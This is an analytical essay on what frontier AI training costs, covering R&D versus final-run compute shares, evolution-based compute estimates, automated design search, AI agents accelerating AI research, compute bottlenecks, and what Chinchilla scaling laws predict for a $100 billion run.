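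These are all shares of spending. Final runs would have a somewhat larger share of the FLOP, because experiments lose more chip time to idle gaps between jobs, crashes and debugging.

Final training runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute at all three companies. The sample is small, but the companies differ in country and business model, and OpenAI's budget is more than twenty times as large as either of the others.

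### Why the experiments cost so much

A researcher with an idea for a better training method first tries it on a small model. If it helps, the team repeats the test on larger models, because many improvements shrink as models grow. Each test is cheap compared with the final run. At GPT-4.5's scale, a trial with 1% of the computation costs about $4 million. But OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute outside its final runs in 2024, enough for more than a thousand such trials, or about 110 trials with 10% of the computation.

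The largest trials, which developers call derisking runs, come last and are meant to find problems before the company commits its biggest cluster for months. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, explained why on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

Skipping experiments can make a large run poor value. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result". Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other developers had found through experiments. This is a guess, because xAI is secretive, but it fits how its competitors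 spend their money.

If a training run fails, or produces a model that the developer decides not to release, its entire cost counts as experimentation. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build GPT-5 that fell short of expectations. OpenAI released it anyway under a lesser name, so its $400 million counts as a final run. Had OpenAI shelved it, the final-run share for 2024 would have been about 2% instead of almost 10%.

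Reinforcement learning has added another large cost. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into producing the attempts. This is inference, which chips run at lower utilisation than ordinary training. Denain and Wu assumed utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 10%, the run of 10²⁴ FLOP from the earlier example costs $5.6 million instead of $2.2 million.

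Developers also use existing models to generate synthetic data, meaning text or solved problems for training the next model. This is inference too, although it belongs in the R&D budget. It also makes a model's training cost harder to define, because if a large model generates training data for a small one, part of the large model's cost arguably belongs to the small one.

Because most of the money pays for finding out what works, a follower should be able to copy the result for much less. It can read the leaders' papers, study their models, or train on their output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on more than 13 million exchanges taken from its model Claude. MiniMax's higher share of final training is consistent with copying, since a copier needs fewer experiments. Z.ai's share does not fit this explanation, and Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive. If followers can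 skip most of the exploration, the first developer to spend $100 billion is paying partly for knowledge that its competitors will get for less.

### What single models cost to train

Cottier and colleagues found the 2.4-fold yearly growth in 45 frontier models from 2016 to 2024. More recent models don't follow such a regular trend.

| Model | Released | Estimated cost of final run | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
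| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $40 million | Amortised hardware and electricity |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | A few tens of millions | Statement by Dario Amodei |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | A few tens of millions | Comments from Anthropic |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $400 million | Chips, days and rent |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $500 million | Epoch AI's estimate |

The table lists GPT-4's training run at $40 million, which is the cost to an owner of the hardware, but GPT-4.5's at $400 million, which is the cost at rental prices. Renting costs about twice as much, so the like-for-like increase is closer to fivefold than tenfold.

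The two Claude models were competitive with the best models of their time and cost about a tenth as much as GPT-4.5. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in the year it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the model's final training run was perhaps 1% of that spending.

Public evidence for 2026 is thin. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database, with data up to July 2026, and finds that the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That puts the record at about $400 million in 2023 dollars, which would fit Grok 4 still holding it a year after its release. If the record had grown 2.4-fold a year, it would have reached about $740 million by July 2026. However, the database covers only some models and developers have become more secretive, so the apparent slowdown may just reflect missing data.

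Anthropic's accounts suggest a higher figure. If two-thirds of its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was R&D, it spent about $6 billion on R&D in those six months. Applying the final-run shares of OpenAI and MiniMax gives $0.6 billion to $1.4 billion for all the final runs of that half-year. Its largest run could therefore have cost around a billion dollars, but this assumes that ratios from other companies and earlier years still hold. The budget has kept growing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

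A $100 billion final training run would cost 200 times as much as Grok 4's, or 100 times as much as a billion-dollar run in 2026.

### Why GPT-5 used less computation than GPT-4.5

Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about a hundred times as much training computation as the last. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Some people took this as a sign that larger runs no longer produced worthwhile gains. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a more specific explanation, based on the two stages of training.

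In the first stage of training, pre-training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. In the second, post-training, developers shape how it uses what it learned, increasingly by reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend about a hundred times as much computation on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, they learned to use post-training much more effectively by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training computation roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its illustration, a model that would have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training can be matched with $20 million and $2 million, about a ninth of the total cost. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it comes from limited data and varies with the test used to measure performance.

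OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got something better than either approach alone. But reinforcement learning on a larger model takes more time and computation at every step, including the experiments needed to get it right. It also needs large collections of well-designed tasks, which OpenAI would have had to build first. The company was in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and the public had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023.

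OpenAI was also short of chips. Continuing the old pattern would have meant a pre-training run of about 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that such a run would have used about half of them for three months. He thought this "would be pretty irresponsible", since OpenAI needed the same chips to serve customers and run experiments.

The cost of a final training run can fall while the cost of development rises, so tracking only final runs can give a false impression of a developer's spending. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Including experiments, GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5, although its final run cost less.

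Epoch AI did not expect the saving to last. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training computation, it would reach the same level in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would double the cost of the whole run, so post-training would no longer be a cheap substitute for pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more computation than GPT-4.5. Josh You nevertheless expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6 models in 2026, but it gave no training figures for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so outsiders may have to estimate those for GPT-6 too.

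### Dividing $100 billion a year

The table shows how a developer would divide $100 billion of computing spending in one year if it used the same ratios as OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025 or MiniMax in 2025. No estimate exists for Anthropic's final training runs, so its row uses OpenAI's figure of 9.6% of R&D compute. Some totals differ from 100 because of rounding.

| Ratios from | Serving customers | Experiments and other R&D | All final runs |
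|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $26 billion | $66 billion | $7 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $40 billion | $55 billion | $6 billion |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $21 billion | $61 billion | $18 billion |

The last column covers every model the developer releases in the year. GPT-4.5 accounted for about five-sixths of OpenAI's spending on final runs, so at the 2024 ratios the largest model's final run would get roughly $6 billion. For a developer that owns 2025 hardware, this pays for about 10²⁸ FLOP, close to what a $100 billion cluster can do in 100 days. A developer that rents at cloud rates would get about half as much.

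These ratios reflect habit, and a developer could concentrate its spending on one run. But even the run that Josh You called irresponsible would have used half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which is an eighth of the year's chip time. An eighth of a $100 billion budget is $12.5 billion.

A developer that split its computing budget in the same proportions as MiniMax would need a budget of about $560 billion to spend $100 billion on final training runs in one year. With OpenAI's 2024 proportions, it would need $1.4 trillion.

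## What a search for general AI would cost

A developer that already knows which design it wants can work out the price of training it from the size of the run and the cost of chips. If nobody yet knows a design that would produce general AI, the developer also has to pay for the failures that come before the success. Most R&D compute already goes on work of this kind, as Epoch AI found. In outline, the bill is:

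*cost of a search = number of trials × cost of one trial*

Both factors vary greatly with the method. Evolution ran an immense number of unguided trials, while a research team tries a few thousand ideas that it has some reason to think will work.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Evolution produced general intelligence, so repeating it by computer is a natural worst case. Cotra's 2020 report included it among six biological comparisons for how much computation a transformative system might need. Epoch AI defines this "evolution anchor" as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Her median estimate was roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. Over a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, that is about 3,000 FLOP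 per second for each worm.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead. They took 10¹⁹ insects, gave each the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons. A very simple simulation of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP per second, and the crudest models need a thousandth of that. A model with realistic electrical behaviour needs 1.2 million, and the most detailed models need up to ten thousand times more. They concluded that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year.

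The lower figure seems to be a mistake. Even at 1 FLOP per second for each neuron, their inputs give 10³⁴ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP over a year, which is close to Cotra's median.

A $100 billion cluster of late-2026 chips performs about 3.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a 100-day run. A search requiring 10⁴¹ FLOP needs about 3 trillion times as much. If the cluster ran only this search for its four-year life, it would perform 4.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP and still fall short by a factor of 200 billion. At that rate, the whole search would cost about $2 × 10²², or nearly 200 million years of the world's present economic output. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, $100 billion would buy enough compute in about 65 years.

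These estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that this simulation would need much physical realism. They also listed ways evolution was inefficient. It did not select for intelligence alone, much of the selection was driven by things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

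A hundred-billion-dollar project would need to reduce the computation by eleven to thirteen orders of magnitude, which is within that range. Copying evolution blindly is therefore infeasible, but a smarter search might still be feasible. Cotra's model allowed for better algorithms to reduce the computation by about five orders of magnitude by 2100, which would still leave it about two million times too large for the cluster.

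### Whether evolution was lucky

The figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP is the compute for one evolutionary history that happened to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much we can infer from its success. They compared a universe where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either universe, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that humans evolved may not by itself show that intelligence is easy to find.

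If evolution produces intelligence on one planet in a thousand, a developer who repeated it faithfully would expect to need about a thousand attempts, which raises the compute required from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP. If the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, no budget would be enough.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were a random pick from all observers. Since every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, our own existence is no evidence of how often that happens. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people also favor hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who began undecided would then consider it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely that intelligence is easy to evolve as that it is hard, and no biological finding could outweigh that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that some people may object to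 drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from almost no evidence.

Those who accept only the Self-Sampling Assumption have to look at the biological record. The selection effect guarantees only that each necessary step happened once, among our own ancestors, so similar developments on other branches provide some useful evidence. Octopuses have memory and use tools, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a small wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Crows and elephants also developed complex learning on separate branches. The path from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals was therefore probably not a fluke. The evidence doesn't show how likely the first nervous systems or human-level intelligence were, because all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same source and none of them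 reached the human level.

The timing of evolution is also evidence against intelligence requiring very many "hard steps", meaning steps that would each usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence requires *n* hard steps, the chance of completing them all within time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. With many hard steps, nearly all of the few successful planets would therefore finish shortly before becoming uninhabitable. Earth produced humans after about 4.5 billion years and has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven hard steps, only (4.5 ÷ 5.6)⁷, or about 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early. With hundreds, finishing this early would be extremely improbable. The same model allows at most one hard step in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor.

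Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects "do not cripple" the argument from evolution. Developers can also ignore some of the luck that evolution may have needed. For example, even if the origin of life was a freak event, that doesn't matter to a developer who starts with artificial neurons. But 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper bound, because the first nervous systems or the last step to human intelligence may have needed luck that we can't detect in the evolutionary record.

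### Automated searches for better designs

Engineers have already built searches that use much less computation than evolution did. These searches save computation by limiting what can vary, scoring each candidate on a small task, or proposing better candidates.

Zoph and Le (2017), two researchers at Google, automated the design of neural network layouts in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. One network proposed layouts, varying features such as the size of each layer and the connections between layers. For each proposal, the system trained a new network on a standard set of small images, measured its accuracy on images not used in training, and used the score to improve later proposals. The search tried 12,800 layouts on 800 graphics chips in about four weeks, or roughly 42 chip-hours per layout.

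A year later Pham and colleagues let all the candidates share one set of trained parameters, so each new layout no longer had to be trained from scratch. Their search found a comparable network in less than a day on a single chip, so much of the earlier expense had evidently come from the search method. Such searches still have a weakness, because people choose the building blocks. Li and Talwalkar showed in 2019 that picking layouts at random from the same building blocks did about as well as several of the sophisticated methods, which suggests that the human choices accounted for most of the performance.

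AutoML-Zero, by Real and colleagues (2020), removed most of the ready-made parts. It started from an empty program and searched for a whole learning program made of elementary operations, such as adding numbers or multiplying matrices. The search copied good programs with random changes and dropped the old ones. It scored programs by their accuracy on image-sorting tasks so small that one processor core could test up to 10,000 programs a second. It needed this speed because a good program could be as rare as one in 10¹². Testing that many at random would take a single core about three years. By building on good programs instead, the search rediscovered small neural networks trained by gradient descent, the basic method behind today's models. This was a striking result, but the method had been in use since the 1980s.

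Developers of language models test changes to the design, data mixture or training settings by training a series of small models, measuring each model's error on unseen text, and using a scaling law to predict how the full-size version would do. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the final error from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. If the full run costs $40 million, a trial of that size costs up to $4,000. A 100-day run on a $100 billion cluster would have an amortised cost of about $7 billion, so a trial would cost up to about $700,000. Developers may discard a design that works only at large scale because it looks useless in the small trials.

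In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, people supply a starting program and an automatic test. A language model suggests changes to the code, the test scores each new program, and the best programs go into the model's instructions for the next round. FunSearch, an earlier system from the same laboratory, needed millions of suggestions per problem, while AlphaEvolve could work with thousands. Because there are fewer programs to test, each test can take longer, and AlphaEvolve's developers considered about 100 hours of computing per program reasonable.

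AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. It also sped up part of the code that trains Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. Solutions to both problems can be scored quickly and reliably, but general AI has no such score. A developer who used a benchmark instead would risk getting a program that does well on the benchmark and little else.

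### How many trials $100 billion pays for

If a developer spends the full $100 billion on trials and owns 2025 hardware that lasts four years, it gets about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Dividing that total by the FLOP each trial uses gives the number of trials it can run.

| Size of each trial | FLOP | Cost of one trial | Trials for $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of GPT-3's run | 3 × 10²¹ | $1,700 | 60 million |
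| GPT-3's run | 3 × 10²³ | $170,000 | 600,000 |
| GPT-4's run | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $12 million | 8,600 |
| Grok 4's run | 5 × 10²⁶ | $280 million | 360 |

The late-2026 chips would multiply these numbers by 2.7. In practice the developer would get fewer trials than the table shows, because the table assumes 40% utilisation and experiments waste more chip time than a final run.

Even with 60 million trials, a blind search would have only about a 0.006% chance of finding a good design if good designs were as rare as in AutoML-Zero, at one in 10¹². The developer could instead start with small trials and move promising ideas up to larger ones. If it split the money equally between the four rows, it could pay for 15 million trials at the smallest size, 150,000 at GPT-3's, about 2,100 at GPT-4's and 90 at Grok 4's.

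No laboratory has enough researchers to think up and interpret 15 million experiments. With a staff of 1,000, each person would have to handle about ten a day for four years. Until recently, this would have been a good reason to doubt that a company could spend the money usefully.

### AI systems that do the research

AI agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, now write much of the code for experiments and run many of the experiments. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Epoch AI, October 2026), Emberson analysed how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valuing that use at the prices outside customers pay. Emberson allowed the growth rate to change over time and found that usage had recently been doubling about once a month.

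OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents in the research organisation ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days. By October, the median had reached $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The rise may partly reflect a switch to more expensive models. OpenAI's own cost is presumably below list price.

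Spending $2,400 a day per researcher comes to $600,000 a year over 250 working days. For a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers, the yearly bill would be $600 million. Between seven and eight more doublings would bring it to $100 billion, so monthly doubling would exceed the budget within a year. Still, agents could use a large part of a $100 billion search budget.

Agents still do some research work much better than other work. In October, without human help, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of requests to watch training runs for problems but only 25% of requests to write code for serving models. Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise may not be due to ability alone. Very little of the agents' output in OpenAI's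 August data was high-level planning, and people still chose which ideas to pursue.

The broadest measurement of the effect on AI development comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when the data included models from all developers. Anthropic removed confidential details before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October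 2026* (2026) states that these included most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That threshold is progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2020 she had used biology to estimate the computation needed for a transformative system, but the speed at which AI improves AI now matters more to the forecast.

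The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecast dates for the same reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that level by November below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point where a company would choose its AI researchers over the best human team in the world if it could have only one. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

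Their methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from their full model, restricted to the cases that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. The latest comes from extending the trend in how much researchers say AI speeds up their work. The agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in METR's assessment, their biggest single source of evidence, would move several of them at once.

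### Whether experiments limit automated research

A laboratory with a million tireless AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. If chips are the limit, adding AI labour soon stops helping. Economists describe such a situation with a production function, here with a constant elasticity of substitution:

*research output = [a × labourᵖ + (1 − a) × computeᵖ]^(1/p)*

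*σ = 1 ÷ (1 − p)*

Labour includes the work of people and agents, compute is what the experiments use, and *a* is the weight of labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, like cooks and ovens, and adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling, which disappears when σ is 1 or more. The table shows the factor by which output grows if compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

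| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 270 | None |

Past data have not settled the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, fitted functions of this kind to the staff and computing of four AI developers. Labour and compute were good substitutes in their basic version, but complements in a second version that assumed useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The estimate of σ therefore depends on whether small trials predict the results of large models well enough, which scaling-law trials also assume.

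OpenAI's experience provides some evidence for a compute limit. The company calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, so compute was scarce, but this doesn't show how useful the extra experiments were. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, possibly because of the agents or the growth in OpenAI's computing.

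METR's findings suggest the opposite. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stressed that METR had observed no strong diminishing returns. This is good evidence that labour had been holding progress back, but weaker evidence about what happens when compute stops growing, because Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

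In a survey at OpenAI, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep the best coding agents. If agents multiply what each person does, being willing to lose 40% of the staff means that agents make the rest about 1.67 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). The answer about compute then determines the weight of labour: 0.52 if σ is 0.5, 0.41 if σ is 1, and 0.36 if σ is 2. All three fit the answers equally well, so the survey doesn't show whether a ceiling exists. But in every case the agents raise total research output by only 22% to 26%.

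That is far below the 1.7-fold acceleration at Anthropic. The survey was hypothetical and covered a different company, and people may be poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Benchmark scores may also overstate the progress.

With σ at 0.5 and the weight from the survey, unlimited labour could raise output at most 2.1-fold on fixed compute. If the figure of 1.7 is right, Anthropic would already be near that ceiling, and further gains would have to come mostly from more chips. The forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could still come true while compute keeps growing, but the explosive growth some people expect afterwards would be much harder to reach. With σ at 1 or above, better agents could keep speeding up research on the same hardware.

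The elasticity also affects how a developer should divide $100 billion between running agents and running their experiments, since both use the same chips. As the cost per unit of agents' work falls, the share of the budget worth spending on agents falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

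## What more computation buys in capability

A 100-day training run on a $100 billion cluster would use about 24 times as much computation as Grok 4's did. Scaling laws predict that this would cut the prediction error that more training can still remove by 43%. No comparable formula exists for how much more useful the model would be, so the best evidence is what earlier increases in computation achieved.

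### The scaling law

The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final error of each to

*L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ*

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is that from its limited training. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are fitted constants.

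Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total computation is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants a larger model has to train it on fewer tokens. Replacing *D* with *C*/6*N* in the formula and setting the derivative with respect to *N* to zero gives the best balance:

*a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ*

Solving for the two quantities gives

*N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))*

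*D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b))*

*G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))*

The fitted values of *a* and *b* are nearly equal, so both exponents are close to one half. A developer with a hundred times the computation should therefore make the model about ten times larger and train it on about ten times as much data.

The constants in the original paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had added to the error. They refitted the formula to 240 of the data points, recovered from a published chart, and got *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *a* = 0.3478 and *b* = 0.3658. The new constants lower the implied ratio from about 70 training tokens per parameter to about 20, which agrees with two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)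 later confirmed that the advice on balancing model size and data holds up well.

### The step from Grok 4 to a hundred-billion-dollar cluster

The table applies the corrected constants to runs of several sizes. "Removable loss" is the loss above *E*, and the last column compares each run's removable loss with the first row's.

| Run | FLOP | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Cut in removable loss |
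|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same computation as Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 trillion | 36 trillion | 1.864 | |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 7.5 trillion | 110 trillion | 1.848 | 34% |
| $100 billion cluster, 2025 hardware | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 12 trillion | 169 trillion | 1.844 | 43% |
| $100 billion cluster, late-2026 chips | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 277 trillion | 1.839 | 53% |
| A hundred times Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁸ | 25 trillion | 339 trillion | 1.838 | 56% |
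| Run with an amortised cost of $100 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 47 trillion | 633 trillion | 1.834 | 65% |

These figures assume that all the computation goes into pre-training and that the developer balances model size against the amount of training data. The first row therefore does not describe Grok 4 itself, because xAI spent part of that computation on reinforcement learning.

Each tenfold increase in computation removes about a third of the removable loss. But the removable part is already small, so the total loss falls by only about 1% from Grok 4's computation to that of the $100 billion cluster. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 15.5% to 15.8%, and an ideal predictor would reach 16.2%.

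The prediction is also a long extrapolation from the data. None of the runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit can have taken much more than 5 × 10²² FLOP, and the cluster's run would take over 200,000 times as much. With the original constants, removable loss would fall by 39% instead of 43%, but the run would need about 530 trillion tokens, three times as many.

Tests of shorter extrapolations give some idea of the errors. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 small runs to predict the loss of seven larger ones, the largest of which used 333 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The best method, which added a machine-learning correction to a scaling law, was off by 0.032 on that largest run, more than the 0.020 improvement predicted from Grok 4's computation to the $100 billion cluster. The scaling law alone was off by 0.149 on average over the seven runs. An error in *E* would cancel in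 a comparison of two large runs because it affects both equally, but an error in the exponents would not.

A better formula may help predict the results of larger runs when there are few runs to fit. *Skaling* (2026) compared the standard formula with a new one on the runs farthest from the fitted data. The standard formula's error was about six times the new one's when the fit used only a sparse selection of runs, but the two had almost the same error when it used the full set.

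### Whether there is enough text

The run on the $100 billion cluster needs 169 trillion tokens. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They think developers can use 10% to 40% of it without lowering model quality. That leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens, so the run would use most of the usable text on the web or repeat it up to about three times.

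Repeating some of the training text does little harm. Villalobos and colleagues therefore count repeated text as up to five times the original amount, which brings the effective stock to about 400 trillion tokens. This is enough for a balanced run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute. A run with an amortised cost of $100 billion would need over 600 trillion tokens. If past trends continue, developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

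Developers can also get more out of each token. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. With the usual methods, repeating the text or enlarging the model eventually increased the loss, because the models memorised the text. Penalising large parameter values up to 30 times as strongly as usual prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. The paper estimates that the usual methods would need 5.2 times as much data to match the two improvements combined.

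If the same saving held for the $100 billion cluster, about 33 trillion tokens would be enough for the run. But the factor of 5.2 describes a limit that models approach only with unlimited computation, and the run would be almost a million times larger than the experiment. However, Kim and colleagues also found the gain with somewhat more data, and they expect it to persist. Saving data this way also uses some of the computation meant to improve the model.

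### Why lower loss does not translate directly into skill

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, most of which are routine. A 1% improvement could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large improvement on a few difficult tokens, such as the result of a calculation. The formula predicts only the average, so it can't be used to tell these cases apart.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found that as loss fell, scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. Scores on the other 28 got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Even changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

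The 39% figure probably understates how predictable frontier models are. Small models often do no better than chance on a difficult task, so scores show no trend until the models are large enough. Scores on BoolQ, a question-answering test, showed no trend in one group of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a much closer connection. Loss alone predicted how well its small models performed on tasks, whether the developers had repeated the training text or paraphrased it. Both findings can be true if loss tracks skill only when the kind of data and the tests stay the same. Developers change their data with every generation of models, so loss is a better guide for comparing models within one family of experiments than for comparing GPT-4 with a 2028 model.

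A small gain on a test of single steps can also turn an unusable agent into a useful one for long tasks. In *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out that a model with a 5% chance of error at each step is likely to go wrong in a conversation of more than 20 steps. If the errors are independent and the model can't correct them, it gets through 20 steps 36% of the time. Reducing the chance of error to 1% raises that to 82%.

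### What earlier increases bought

GPT-4 used about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%. Extra computation was only part of the reason. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their scaling law, had already achieved more than half of that improvement, scoring 67.5% with about twice GPT-3's computation, although the last points are probably harder to gain.

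GPT-4.5 was a smaller step, trained with an estimated 3 to 12 times as much computation as GPT-4. If every doubling counts equally, that is between a quarter and three-fifths of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Many users were disappointed, and Josh You told Transformer he believed that OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. So small a step should have brought only a modest gain, so these results are poor evidence that scaling had stopped working. The coding comparison does show that a competitor with better methods can cancel the advantage of a larger training run.

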